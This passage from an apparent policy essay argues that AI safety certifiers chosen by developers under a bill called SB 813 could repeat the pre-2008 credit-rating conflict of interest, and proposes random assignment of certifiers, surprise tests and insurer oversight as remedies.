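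This is simplified, because some companies are honest even when cheating pays, and a court might add a penalty for fraud. But it suggests that a rater should improve its surprise tests before insurers or lawmakers start to depend on its grades. If it waits, it will have to catch companies that have much more to lose and can afford better lawyers.

Credit ratings show what can happen when rules rely on agencies paid by the issuers of the securities they rate, as American financial rules did before 2008. The agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the official inquiry into the crisis called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Congress responded in 2010 by telling regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

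SB 813 would create a similar temptation if developers could choose their certifier. A certifier that refused certificates would lose customers to one that granted them, and the certificate would protect a developer in court even if the tests behind it were weak. The state could reduce this risk by assigning certifiers at random and withdrawing approval from any whose certified products kept failing surprise tests.

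Insurers have a better reason to check, because they lose money when a test makes a risky system look safe. An insurer that sold cover to a company with safeguards tuned to the test would pay for the resulting accidents, up to the limit of the policy.
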